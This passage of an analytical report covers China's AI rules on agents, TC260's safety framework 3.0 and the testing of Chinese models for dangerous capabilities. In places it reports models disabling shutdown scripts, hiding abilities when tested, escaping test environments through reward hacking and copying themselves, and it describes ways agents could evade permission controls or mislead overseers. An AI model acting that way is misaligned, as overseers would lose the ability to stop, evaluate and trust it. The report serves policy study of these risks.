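The government has considered a single AI law. In its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, it said it was preparing a draft, but its 2025 plan referred only to legislative work for AI's "healthy development". Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who led one of the expert drafts, argued that the government had changed its approach without abandoning the idea. In her account, AI calls for changes to many laws, and officials can make some of them now, such as amending road traffic law to deal with assisted driving. They can also issue "small, fast, and targeted"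 regulations while they work towards broader legislation.

This approach lets regulators act quickly. The CAC issued the Interim Measures less than eight months after ChatGPT appeared, and a statute would probably have taken much longer. The approach also suits a government that wants companies to use AI widely and doesn't want to settle every rule while the technology is changing.

The resulting set of rules is hard to follow and has gaps. According to one proposal for a national law, described by Geopolitechs, existing statutes mostly regulate single elements, such as data or personal information, and local AI regulations have too little legal force to deal with systems used across regions. Zhang and other experts, including one from DeepSeek, have also called for simpler and more consistent rules, possibly through a consolidated law.

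The State Council's 2026 plan called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was still reporting on drafts by experts.

### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can plan and carry out tasks, often by using other software. For example, an agent could buy a train ticket instead of just recommending a train, as a chatbot might. Rules about what a model tells its users do not fully cover agents, because an agent can cause harm without producing any forbidden text.

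Chinese authorities began issuing documents specifically about AI agents in quick succession in 2026, partly because of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Xinhua reports that a national database recorded 111 vulnerabilities associated with OpenClaw between 14 and 28 April.

| Document | Date | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on the use and development of agents | 8 May 2026 | Government policy, with no penalties of its own |
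| Guide to deploying and using agents | 1 July 2026 | Final practice guide, voluntary |
| Guide to agent interactions | 29 July 2026 | Draft practice guide |
| Guide to developing agents securely | 18 September 2026 | Draft practice guide |
| Basic security requirements for agent applications | Project approved 27 June 2026 | Mandatory once finished and in force |

#### The May policy

The CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, jointly issued the May policy. It lists "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to the translation Reuters used in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, published by The Tribune. The phrase comes at the end of a list that includes data poisoning, privacy leaks and system vulnerabilities, which suggests that the agencies see loss of control largely as a security failure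 to prevent through engineering. The phrase could describe an agent that keeps deleting files after its user tells it to stop, as well as something far more serious.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) links the risk to agents' autonomy and the extensive permissions people give them. The policy mainly addresses this by dividing decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. Users should always know what the agent has decided and have the final say.

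The policy does not sort particular actions into these groups, so someone has to do that for each product. For example, an email agent might be free to organise an inbox, need permission to write to a customer and have no authority to approve a contract.

Regulation is also meant to depend on what people use the agent for. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the relevant industry regulator will decide which uses to allow, and they can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the policy relies more on companies' own assessments and on the platforms that distribute agents.

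The policy's safety provisions set no deadlines or fines, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Regulators would need other laws, or new rules, to punish a company for falling short. Reuters makes the policy sound stricter than it is by describing it as "rules" that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. In the translation, this passage is part of a programme for developing security tools.

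Geopolitechs also reports that many Chinese experts find American fears of runaway agents exaggerated. They argue that people can still limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, or switch it off. This is reasonable if the limits hold. But Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned on 1 September about frontier models that bypass sandboxes (closed test environments) and attack real systems. A model that can do this may also be able to get around other limits.

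#### The practice guides

TC260's July guide is more practical. It covers the assessment, preparation, deployment, use and suspension of AI agents, according to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026). Under the guide, an organisation should assess an agent before using it, fix weaknesses before deployment and strictly control its permissions. When the organisation retires the agent, it should securely erase all the data.

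The guide is meant to help individuals and organisations comply with existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. A company that ignored the guide would not automatically break the law, but it might do so if its agent then leaked customers' data.

The September draft covers an earlier stage, when developers build the agent system. The July guide was published three months after its draft, and at the same pace the September guide would be published in the second half of December 2026. Another draft, from late July, covers how agents identify themselves and control access when they interact with each other or with outside tools.

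TC260 is also working on rules for the data that agents process. Under one proposal, an agent's summary of a confidential document would need the same protection as the original, according to SESEC's *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026). Two people might have to verify an agent's actions in high-impact settings such as critical infrastructure.

#### The mandatory standard

The most important of these documents, a mandatory agent standard, is not yet final. The national standards administration approved the project in a notice of 27 June, 国家标准委 (2026). The CAC is in charge, and TC260 will organise the work. The notice lists three drafters: the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre. The list includes no leading model developer, unlike the one for the security assessment standard, though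 other drafters may join later.

The notice allows 18 months, so the standard would be finished in late December 2027. That is the longest period for any of the 29 projects in the notice, most of which concern machinery. Companies would not have to comply until the standard took effect, which could be later still. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that the standard would be the first mandatory one of its kind in the world.

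Its official English title refers to "artificial intelligence agent application", so it will probably focus on agents in use. It may contain little about how developers train the underlying models or test them for dangerous capabilities.

### Inspections and penalties

Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, regulators can inspect a service, even after launch, and require the provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithm works. The provider must also give technical help.

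Article 21 mainly refers regulators to other laws for penalties. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

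The CAC's April 2026 campaign covered more than 14,000 websites, apps and other products, which shows that the regulator can act on a large scale. But the total combines warnings, fines and removals, and it counts AI developers together with small websites that may only have used someone else's model.

In individual cases, such as that of the companion app Zhumengdao, regulators have mostly objected to content or missing filings. No binding rule limits how good a model can be at hacking, so it is unsurprising that none of these cases was brought over that ability.

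In April 2026, China's foreign investment review office blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus and ordered the parties to undo the deal. China Policy reads this as a sign that Beijing considers agents strategically sensitive. The decision concerned who could own the technology and did not establish whether Manus's agents were safe.

### How often do regulators look again?

The CAC says the agent policy builds safety and control into the "entire process" of research, deployment and promotion. Chinese rules do apply at most stages of a model's life, but that does not mean anyone checks compliance throughout.

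A developer can change a model substantially after the authorities have examined it. The recommended standard calls for a new security assessment after an important update, but the provider carries out the assessment, so reassessment depends largely on which updates the provider considers important. The CAC's regular announcements report the number of new filings and registrations, but not how many services officials have retested.

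Re-examining every service would be a large task. If each of the 1,245 services on the CAC's list had one important update a year, officials would need to repeat about 207 examinations every two months, in addition to handling new filings. They completed 133 new filings in September and October. Officials could use a shorter test for updates, but leading developers often release several versions a year.

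The police inspections of 2026 are the strongest evidence that the state re-examines services after they complete filing or registration. Inspectors found training-data problems at most of the companies, and many had been out of compliance until the inspections. The original examination may have missed these problems, or they may have arisen later.

Officials may also re-test important models without announcing it, especially after a complaint or a politically sensitive answer. The CAC's provincial offices make this easier than it would be for a single central agency. But Poe Zhao points out that Chinese rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed such a role at American developers, with outside evaluators following training as it happens. US law does not require this either.

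## How does China's official framework treat loss of control and other severe risks?

China's binding rules on AI contain almost nothing about models that deceive their testers or escape their operators' control. The AI Safety Governance Framework is the main official document that discusses these risks. TC260 writes it under the CAC's guidance and has revised it every September since 2024. The framework is not binding, but it is among the best public evidence of which severe risks Chinese regulators take seriously and what they may require later.

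### Three versions in three years

TC260 released version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024 to help carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposals for international cooperation on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as a "toolbox" of risks, principles and general countermeasures. The risks included malicious users who could obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. Version 1.0 also covered an extreme scenario in which AI becomes self-aware and escapes human control, alongside job losses, data centres' electricity use and students losing their creativity by relying on AI.

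Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, with more than 30 safety measures arranged by stage, from research to everyday use. For example, developers should be able to restore an earlier version of a model. The technical measures included kill switches for operators to shut systems down. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* identifies the main changes as a finer classification of risks and the introduction of principles for grading them. Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

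TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. The drafters included the CAC's data and technical support centre, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the new version pays closer attention to agents because models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

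| Version | Main additions | Severe risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | First official list of AI risks, with general countermeasures | Weapons knowledge; self-aware AI beyond human control |
| 2.0 (2025) | Risk grading, principles for trustworthy AI, measures for each stage | The same risks in more detail |
| 3.0 (2026) | Separate sections on agents and robots, an agent appendix, a regulatory sandbox | Also models that deceive evaluators, resist shutdown or attack real systems, and AI that improves itself |

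Each version of the framework is more detailed than the last. Geopolitechs called version 1.0 a "declaration" and version 2.0 an "instruction manual". A year later OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, called version 3.0 a practical manual and version 2.0 merely the legend on a map.

### How version 3.0 is organised

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a Chinese text followed by an English one. It begins with five principles:

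1. Welcome innovation while ensuring safety.
2. Match the response to the risk, and adjust it quickly.
3. Combine technical measures with good management.
4. Cooperate internationally and share the benefits.
5. Ensure trustworthy use and prevent loss of control.

The introduction to the principles makes promoting innovation the first priority but also calls for research into shared international norms for catastrophic AI risks. Under the first principle, the authorities should act promptly against risks to human survival and development, and to national security and the public interest. The fifth principle calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times.

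TC260 sorts AI risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, including its models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks arise when people use the technology, misuse it or give it power to act. Derived risks are wider effects on society, the environment and ethics.

Loss of control appears in all three classes of risk. A model that disobeys its user is an inherent risk, an agent that drifts from its task is an application risk, and AI that escapes human control altogether is a derived risk. Engineers could look for the first two in products today. This is a substantial change from the 2024 version, which, according to Geopolitechs, treated loss of control mainly as a remote scenario about AI self-awareness.

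The next chapter gives technical countermeasures for each class of risk. A chapter on governance covers policy design, testing capacity, the regulatory sandbox, company management and international consensus. The final chapter gives separate guidelines for developing models, building and deploying applications, operating them and using them. Three appendices cover risk grading, agents and trustworthy AI.

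### Models that deceive testers or resist shutdown

TC260 warns that a model pursuing a goal may depart from expected behaviour by breaking rules, obtaining system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypassing security measures. It says the model may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

A separate box gives three examples from what TC260 calls industry reports. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after a user told them to shut down. Others recognised that they were being tested and, to get a more favourable result, deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Models also broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to raise their test scores.

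The last example closely matches a July 2026 incident, though TC260 names no company or model. In that incident, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that OpenAI identified "reward hacking" as a main cause, meaning that a model finds a way to maximise its score without doing the task as its developers intended. A model can therefore break out of a test without seeking freedom or power.

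Chinese developers face the same problem. Colville cites a June 2026 paper in which Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that training a model hard towards an imperfect goal inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that developers cannot simply patch it.

According to TC260, such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt a model, and also the validity of safety evaluations. The second problem applies to China's own approval process, because the security assessment relies on a model behaving roughly the same way in testing as in use. If a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour, a good score is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use, and asking more questions of the same kind would not solve the problem.

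### Self-improvement, cyberattacks and weapons

In the preface, TC260, an official standards body, says that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, with models that learn, optimise and improve themselves recursively. It asks whether the speed and direction of this progress could go beyond what people can predict and control. TC260 calls for vigilance, but the preface contains no specific steps for developers to take.

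The section on cybersecurity is more concrete and describes three problems:

- **Attack skills spread.** Someone with little technical knowledge can order a complex attack in ordinary language, or even build a cyberweapon that operates by itself.
- **Defences fall behind.** Many rely on fixed rules and known patterns, which an attacker's AI can learn to avoid. Countries' unequal progress in AI also upsets the balance of power in cyberspace.
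- **Agents attack on their own initiative.** An agent with a legitimate task may decide that breaking into a system is the best way to finish it.

The third problem combines a cyberattack with loss of control, since nobody asked for the attack. TC260 says that in serious cases such an attack could cause a large-scale incident without warning. TC260 reports in another box that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks and broken out of test environments. It says the danger grows when an agent can run programs, change files and use a network but its developer has not restrained, isolated or monitored it well enough.

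The framework has covered weapons risks since 2024. Geopolitechs describes the risk in the first two versions as the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons. Knowledge is only part of the danger, because a model could also correct someone's mistakes in a procedure whose basic steps are already public. OhmyNews finds that version 3.0 includes the catastrophic risks that concern American lawmakers, along with many risks they do not usually treat as AI safety problems.

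### Open models, closed models and export controls

TC260 criticizes both closed and open models. The developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, so the rules are opaque, outsiders cannot easily audit them and users cannot adapt them. With an open model, people can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and the developer cannot send a fix to every copy.

These criticisms are fair to both, and the second matters more for China, whose leading developers often release open-weight models. The framework does not treat openness as inherently safe, even though Chinese companies promote it as an advantage. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a fuller version of the interview with Wen, the interviewer notes that version 3.0 names prohibited acts for people who download and use open-source models. Since the framework is guidance, no one can enforce these prohibitions unless another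 rule supports them.

The section on computing facilities lists foreign export controls as an inherent safety risk. TC260 accuses unnamed countries of using technological monopolies and export controls to block the AI supply chain, which could cut off chips, software, tools and services. This is a safety issue if, for example, a hospital can no longer get security updates for the software its AI system runs on. But export controls come from government policy rather than from any defect in the technology, and China's dispute with the United States better explains why they are on the list.

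OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 also covers threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare", the loss of cultural diversity and obstacles to carbon neutrality. The appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to have to choose sides. The document covers so many risks that including one shows only that the drafters thought it worth mentioning. The grading system better indicates how they want companies and regulators to set priorities.

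### How Appendix 1 grades risks

The framework grades a system's risk by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The same model could therefore receive a low grade as a writing aid in a small office and a high one if it helped to run a power grid. According to OhmyNews, there are five risk levels, and individual industries are expected to develop their own detailed rules.

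This approach suits ordinary products because a mistake usually matters more in a hospital than in a game, and a fault matters more if it affects millions of people than if it affects ten. It also lets regulators avoid putting the same burden on every company that uses a powerful model.

The rating system fits frontier models less well because two of its three dimensions depend on how people use the system. A model with exceptional hacking ability that its developer kept in-house would rate high for intelligence but low for scale. Yet the escapes TC260 describes happened during testing, before the models were widely used. The US order of June 2026 avoids this problem because it classifies models by hacking ability, but it barely addresses other dangers.

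### How Appendix 2 would control agents

The appendix on agents is the longest of the three, at about nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages. OhmyNews compares it to a personnel system in which an agent goes through something like hiring, delegation, approval and retirement.

Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its invoices. The company would first give the agent its own identity, so that records distinguish the agent's actions from those of employees. It would then grant only the permissions the job requires, perhaps to read invoices and prepare payments but not to change suppliers' bank details. A person would approve high-risk actions, such as an unusually large transfer. When the company stopped using the agent, it would cancel the agent's credentials and end any processes still running.

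Much of this is ordinary computer security, and it should work well against common failures. If a fake invoice contains hidden instructions that hijack the agent, narrow permissions limit how much money the attacker can steal. Cancelling credentials stops a forgotten agent from acting months later.

The measures are less reliable against a model that looks for ways around them, which TC260 warns some models may do. A permission system helps only if the agent cannot obtain more permissions, and human approval helps only if the person approving an action understands it. An agent could divide one dangerous action into many harmless-looking steps, or give a false account of what it was doing. The company would then need monitoring that did not depend on the agent's reports.

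### What the regulatory sandbox is for

The framework also proposes a regulatory sandbox, a legal arrangement in which companies try out a product under official supervision and with some relief from the usual rules or penalties. This is different from the closed environments in which developers test models.

According to OhmyNews, the proposal would set entry criteria and conditions for exemption from liability in each field. For example, a company developing a care robot might try it in a few nursing homes while regulators watched for accidents. If the company followed the agreed conditions, it could avoid some penalties when something went wrong. Regulators would learn about the product before deciding on permanent rules.

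TC260 presents the sandbox mainly as a way to give new technology room for mistakes and correction, so it is more an aid to innovation than a defence against loss of control. It could serve both purposes if companies had to share results on dangerous behaviour to enter it, but relief from liability would do little to contain a model that escaped onto the internet.

### What officials said in September 2026

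Several officials discussed severe AI risks in September. On 1 September, Wang Lihong of the CAC warned about models that break out of sandboxes and attack real systems. Her concern closely matches the examples in version 3.0 of the framework, which TC260 released two weeks later.

State security minister Chen Yixin was more concerned about foreign models. On 13 September he wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. He called for AI security to be strengthened comprehensively. The danger he described would exist even if the models obeyed their users perfectly, since those users could be China's adversaries.

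China's foreign ministry responded to American researchers and executives who had warned about AI and called for slower development. On 14 September, spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", Channel NewsAsia reported. The next day, he called for prompt safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

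These two statements can be reconciled, because Beijing can believe that AI might escape control and still reject a slowdown that it expects to benefit its rivals. Chinese state media had portrayed the American proposals as an attempt to preserve US dominance, and a China Daily editorial called them a "coordinated play". Guo favoured a leading role for the United Nations, where China would have more influence than in an arrangement among American companies.

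Diplomacy may also have affected the wording of version 3.0, since President Xi was due to meet President Trump later that month. But the release date is weak evidence of this, because TC260 had released both earlier versions in September too.

In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technical support centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Li Yangchun, of another institute that helped to draft the framework, described a system of company self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang's remarks suggest that this system is far from complete. His list does not include tests of whether a model would deceive an evaluator or resist shutdown.

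### Does the framework foreshadow binding rules?

The framework may be an early draft of obligations that regulators will impose once they know how to write them, or it may let the government show concern about severe risks without restricting companies it wants to succeed.

The first reading fits how Chinese regulation often develops. Geopolitechs considers version 1.0 valuable mainly because it laid the groundwork for more detailed rules. OhmyNews describes the framework as leading to national standards, then to industry rules and finally to companies' own procedures. The same committee writes both the framework and the standards, and it has already turned one technical document into the national standard that companies use for the security assessment.

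Agents provide the best evidence for this reading. Version 2.0 appeared in September 2025. In May 2026, the government issued its policy on agents, which lists "operational loss of control" as a risk, and in June the standards authorities approved work on a mandatory agent standard. Lawyers writing for Mondaq used version 2.0's definition of an agent to help explain the May policy. This sequence shows that a concern in the framework can reach binding rules fairly quickly, though it doesn't prove that the framework caused the later documents, because agents were becoming popular anyway.

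The framework can also affect companies before a formal rule exists. In the China Central Television interview that China Daily excerpted, Wen said regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark when they supervise companies. A company that had followed none of the framework's advice could find it harder to defend itself after an accident, particularly if it had also broken a general duty in cybersecurity or data law.

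The record on other severe risks supports the second reading. Version 1.0, released in September 2024, covered weapons knowledge and AI beyond human control. About seven months later, TC260 completed the national standard for the security assessment, and none of its 31 risks concerned a model's dangerous capabilities. The guide to AI emergencies came out in the same month as version 2.0 and did not mention loss of control. TC260 could have used either document to turn its concerns into tests or reporting categories.

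Some later measures have also been voluntary. In January 2026, TC260 published a draft practice guide on the safe use of AI. On 4 November 2026, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and other organisations launched a self-regulatory pact on AI agents. According to 联合早报's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026), the pact calls for risk assessments, monitoring and automatic cut-offs to prevent agents from exceeding their permissions or getting out of control.

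Companies may be doing more than the public record shows. Colville points out that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Regulators could be pressing a developer to fix a dangerous model without announcing it. The lack of known penalties over loss of control is therefore weak evidence that officials are doing nothing. It is harder to explain the missing tests in published standards by pointing to private enforcement.

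The first reading is more convincing for agents and cybersecurity, and the second for deception, self-improvement and weapons. One practical reason is that a regulator can write a clear rule about an agent's permissions and check whether a company followed it. It is much harder to set a pass mark for whether a model is hiding its abilities, and testers in every country are still working out how to do it. Another is that a rule against dangerous capabilities could delay the strongest Chinese models, while a rule about permissions mainly affects how companies use them.

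Even for agents, the process is slow. If the mandatory agent standard meets its December 2027 deadline, it will arrive 27 months after version 2.0. A similar delay after version 3.0 would last until December 2028, although one example is a poor basis for a forecast. The standard's contents will provide better evidence. It could require developers to show that an agent stops when a person tells it to, even if that leaves its task unfinished. If it covers only identities, permissions and records, there will still be no binding test for the resistance to shutdown that TC260 warns about.

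## Who tests Chinese models for dangerous capabilities, and what have they found?

Several Chinese institutes test whether AI models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, and whether they show signs of loss of control. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have published the most detailed results. American and British government testers also examine Chinese models, usually after release. They have found that the strongest Chinese models are worse at hacking than the best American ones, and that the Chinese models' safeguards do little to stop a user from using the models in an attack. None of these testers can block a model's release in China.

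### The testers and their powers

| Tester | Who is behind it | Does it see models before release? | What follows a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | The state | Its latest report covers models already available | Nothing automatic |
| Concordia AI | An independent social enterprise | Not as a rule | Publicity, and advice to developers that want it |
| CAICT and the AI industry alliance | MIIT and member companies | No public sign of it | Nothing automatic |
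| CnAISDA | Its member institutions | It runs no tests | Nothing |
| MIIT-led benchmark | The central government | Not announced | Not announced |
| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | The US and British governments | Rarely, for Chinese models | No legal effect in China |

Concordia is the only Chinese tester in the table that is not part of the state or industry, but it works closely with developers. In November 2026, Concordia and three employees of Z.ai, which makes some of China's strongest open-weight models, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). The framework describes Concordia as independent and names no funder.

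The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is MIIT's research institute and helps run the country's AI industry alliance. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed the alliance's safety commitments. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses and to be more open about what the models can do. The commitments are voluntary, and a company that breaks them faces no legal penalty.

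CnAISDA represents Chinese AI safety work abroad, much as a government safety institute would, and its members pay for their own testing. The MIIT-led benchmark could eventually have more force than any of the others, because MIIT regulates industry and could require companies to use it. But if the benchmark covers only the data leaks and hallucinations reported in July 2026, testing for dangerous capabilities will still be left to the institutes.

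One major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. The think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025 and revised it in July 2026. It is the closest Chinese equivalent to the safety policies of American developers, although no company has to follow it.

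The framework sets two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching one. The July 2026 version has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

To place a model, assessors consider where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible. They then assign it to a zone:

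- **Green:** the developer can release the model with standard precautions.
- **Yellow:** the model needs stronger safeguards and specific authorisation.
- **Red:** the developer should restrict or suspend development or release.

The same ability can therefore fall in different zones. A model that is good at finding software flaws might be in the green zone if only a bank's security team could use it, and in the yellow zone if anyone could.

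Tse and colleagues argue for stricter thresholds when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. Assessors can judge a closed model with its filters and monitoring in place, but they should judge an open model by what a skilled, well-funded team could make it do after retraining it. Most published evaluations of Chinese models do not meet this standard.

### What Shanghai AI Laboratory found

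The laboratory's latest technical report is Liu, Yu and colleagues' *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (15 February 2026). The researchers tested eight Chinese models and five American ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, Z.ai's GLM-4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3-max, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not test any DeepSeek models.

To test cyberattack skills, the researchers first gave models "capture the flag" puzzles, which require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Models with stronger reasoning were better at hacking. They solved easy and medium puzzles quickly but failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own mistakes. For a more realistic test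 of whether models could carry out an attack alone, the team expanded its set of simulated environments to 32.

In the work on deception, Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated areas if only 1% to 5% of its training data was flawed. A low percentage of bad data is therefore not necessarily safe, which is relevant to China's security assessment standard because it accepts a training-data sample in which up to 4% of the items fail human review. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the standard covers illegal and harmful content, while the experiment used examples of bad behaviour.

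The researchers also studied agents that build up their own memory and tools as they work. Some learned unsafe shortcuts, such as reward hacking, or reused unsafe tools. Reminding the agents to be safe gave only superficial protection. Newer reasoning models were much better at changing opinions, but a training method the team developed cut the shift in opinion by up to 62%. The researchers also tested whether models would copy themselves to other machines when threatened with termination.

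The update did not retest biological and chemical risks. Shanghai AI Lab's main public findings on those risks are in its first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which placed every model in the green or yellow zone.

| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
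| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models |

The cyber result is now out of date. Even the February report covers only models available by 31 January 2026, and by July a Chinese model could complete a simulated attack on a small company network without human help. A laboratory that publishes once or twice a year cannot keep up with developers that release a model every few months.

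### Concordia's monitoring platform

Concordia tries to solve this problem by testing models repeatedly with the same methods. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* calls the platform the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks, and says its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, tracked 15 leading developers worldwide.

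Concordia AI reported that by May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. One would expect this pattern if developers were training their models to refuse dangerous requests, because refusals prevent some misuse but do little about an agent that misbehaves while carrying out a harmless task.

Concordia launched a second version of the platform on 19 July. In August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. The rise does not mean that a catastrophe had become several times more likely, because an index can jump when a model crosses a threshold even if the model's abilities have improved gradually. But the upward direction matches the American and British results from the same summer.

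Other Chinese researchers are entering the field. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of frontier-risk tests from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Chinese evaluators once concentrated on toxicity, bias and content, but they are paying more attention to power-seeking and to chemical and biological misuse, according to slides based on data from Concordia AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the science of measuring these risks is immature everywhere.

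### How far behind the frontier is DeepSeek?

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by then, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

To calculate the gap, CAISI (2026) borrowed a statistical method from school examinations. The method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, each task has a difficulty, δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

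P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five subjects and to each benchmark within a subject. It then converted the abilities to a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI plotted the scores against release dates and compared the trends for the two countries.

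V4 Pro took nine of the benchmarks. The weights below show how much each would count if CAISI's rule applied to those nine alone.

| Benchmark | Task | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 20% | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 10% | 78% | 60% | 44% |
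| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 10% | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 10% | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Three mathematics contests | School competition problems | 20% | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |

The gap comes almost entirely from the first three rows, which carry half the weight. On the other six benchmarks, V4 Pro was at most seven points behind GPT-5.5, and it beat Opus 4.6 on four of them. A different choice of subjects could have produced a much smaller gap. On DeepSeek's own selection, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were only two months old.

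There is still a good case for CAISI's selection. It committed to the benchmarks before seeing the results, while DeepSeek could choose which scores to publish. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public, so developers are less likely to have trained on the answers. The mathematics tests were also too easy to separate the leading models. V4 Pro's weakness on unfamiliar tasks is therefore probably real, and those tasks matter more than exam questions for assessing the risk of autonomous hacking.

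The hacking score is less reliable because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the puzzles, yet hacking counts for a fifth of the total. The final figure also depends on release dates, so it doesn't measure the gap between the two countries' unreleased models.

CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met its criteria for similar ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive. This is a narrow comparison, since the result depends on the choice of reference model and CAISI used only one. Still, it favoured the Chinese developer, whereas in 2025 CAISI had found DeepSeek's models behind on cost.

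The lead among Chinese developers changes quickly. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release. DeepSeek held the lead in April 2026, and by June Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in the world.

### Security and censorship

The V4 Pro evaluation covered only capability and cost. CAISI's main findings on DeepSeek's security and censorship come from its September 2025 evaluation of earlier models.

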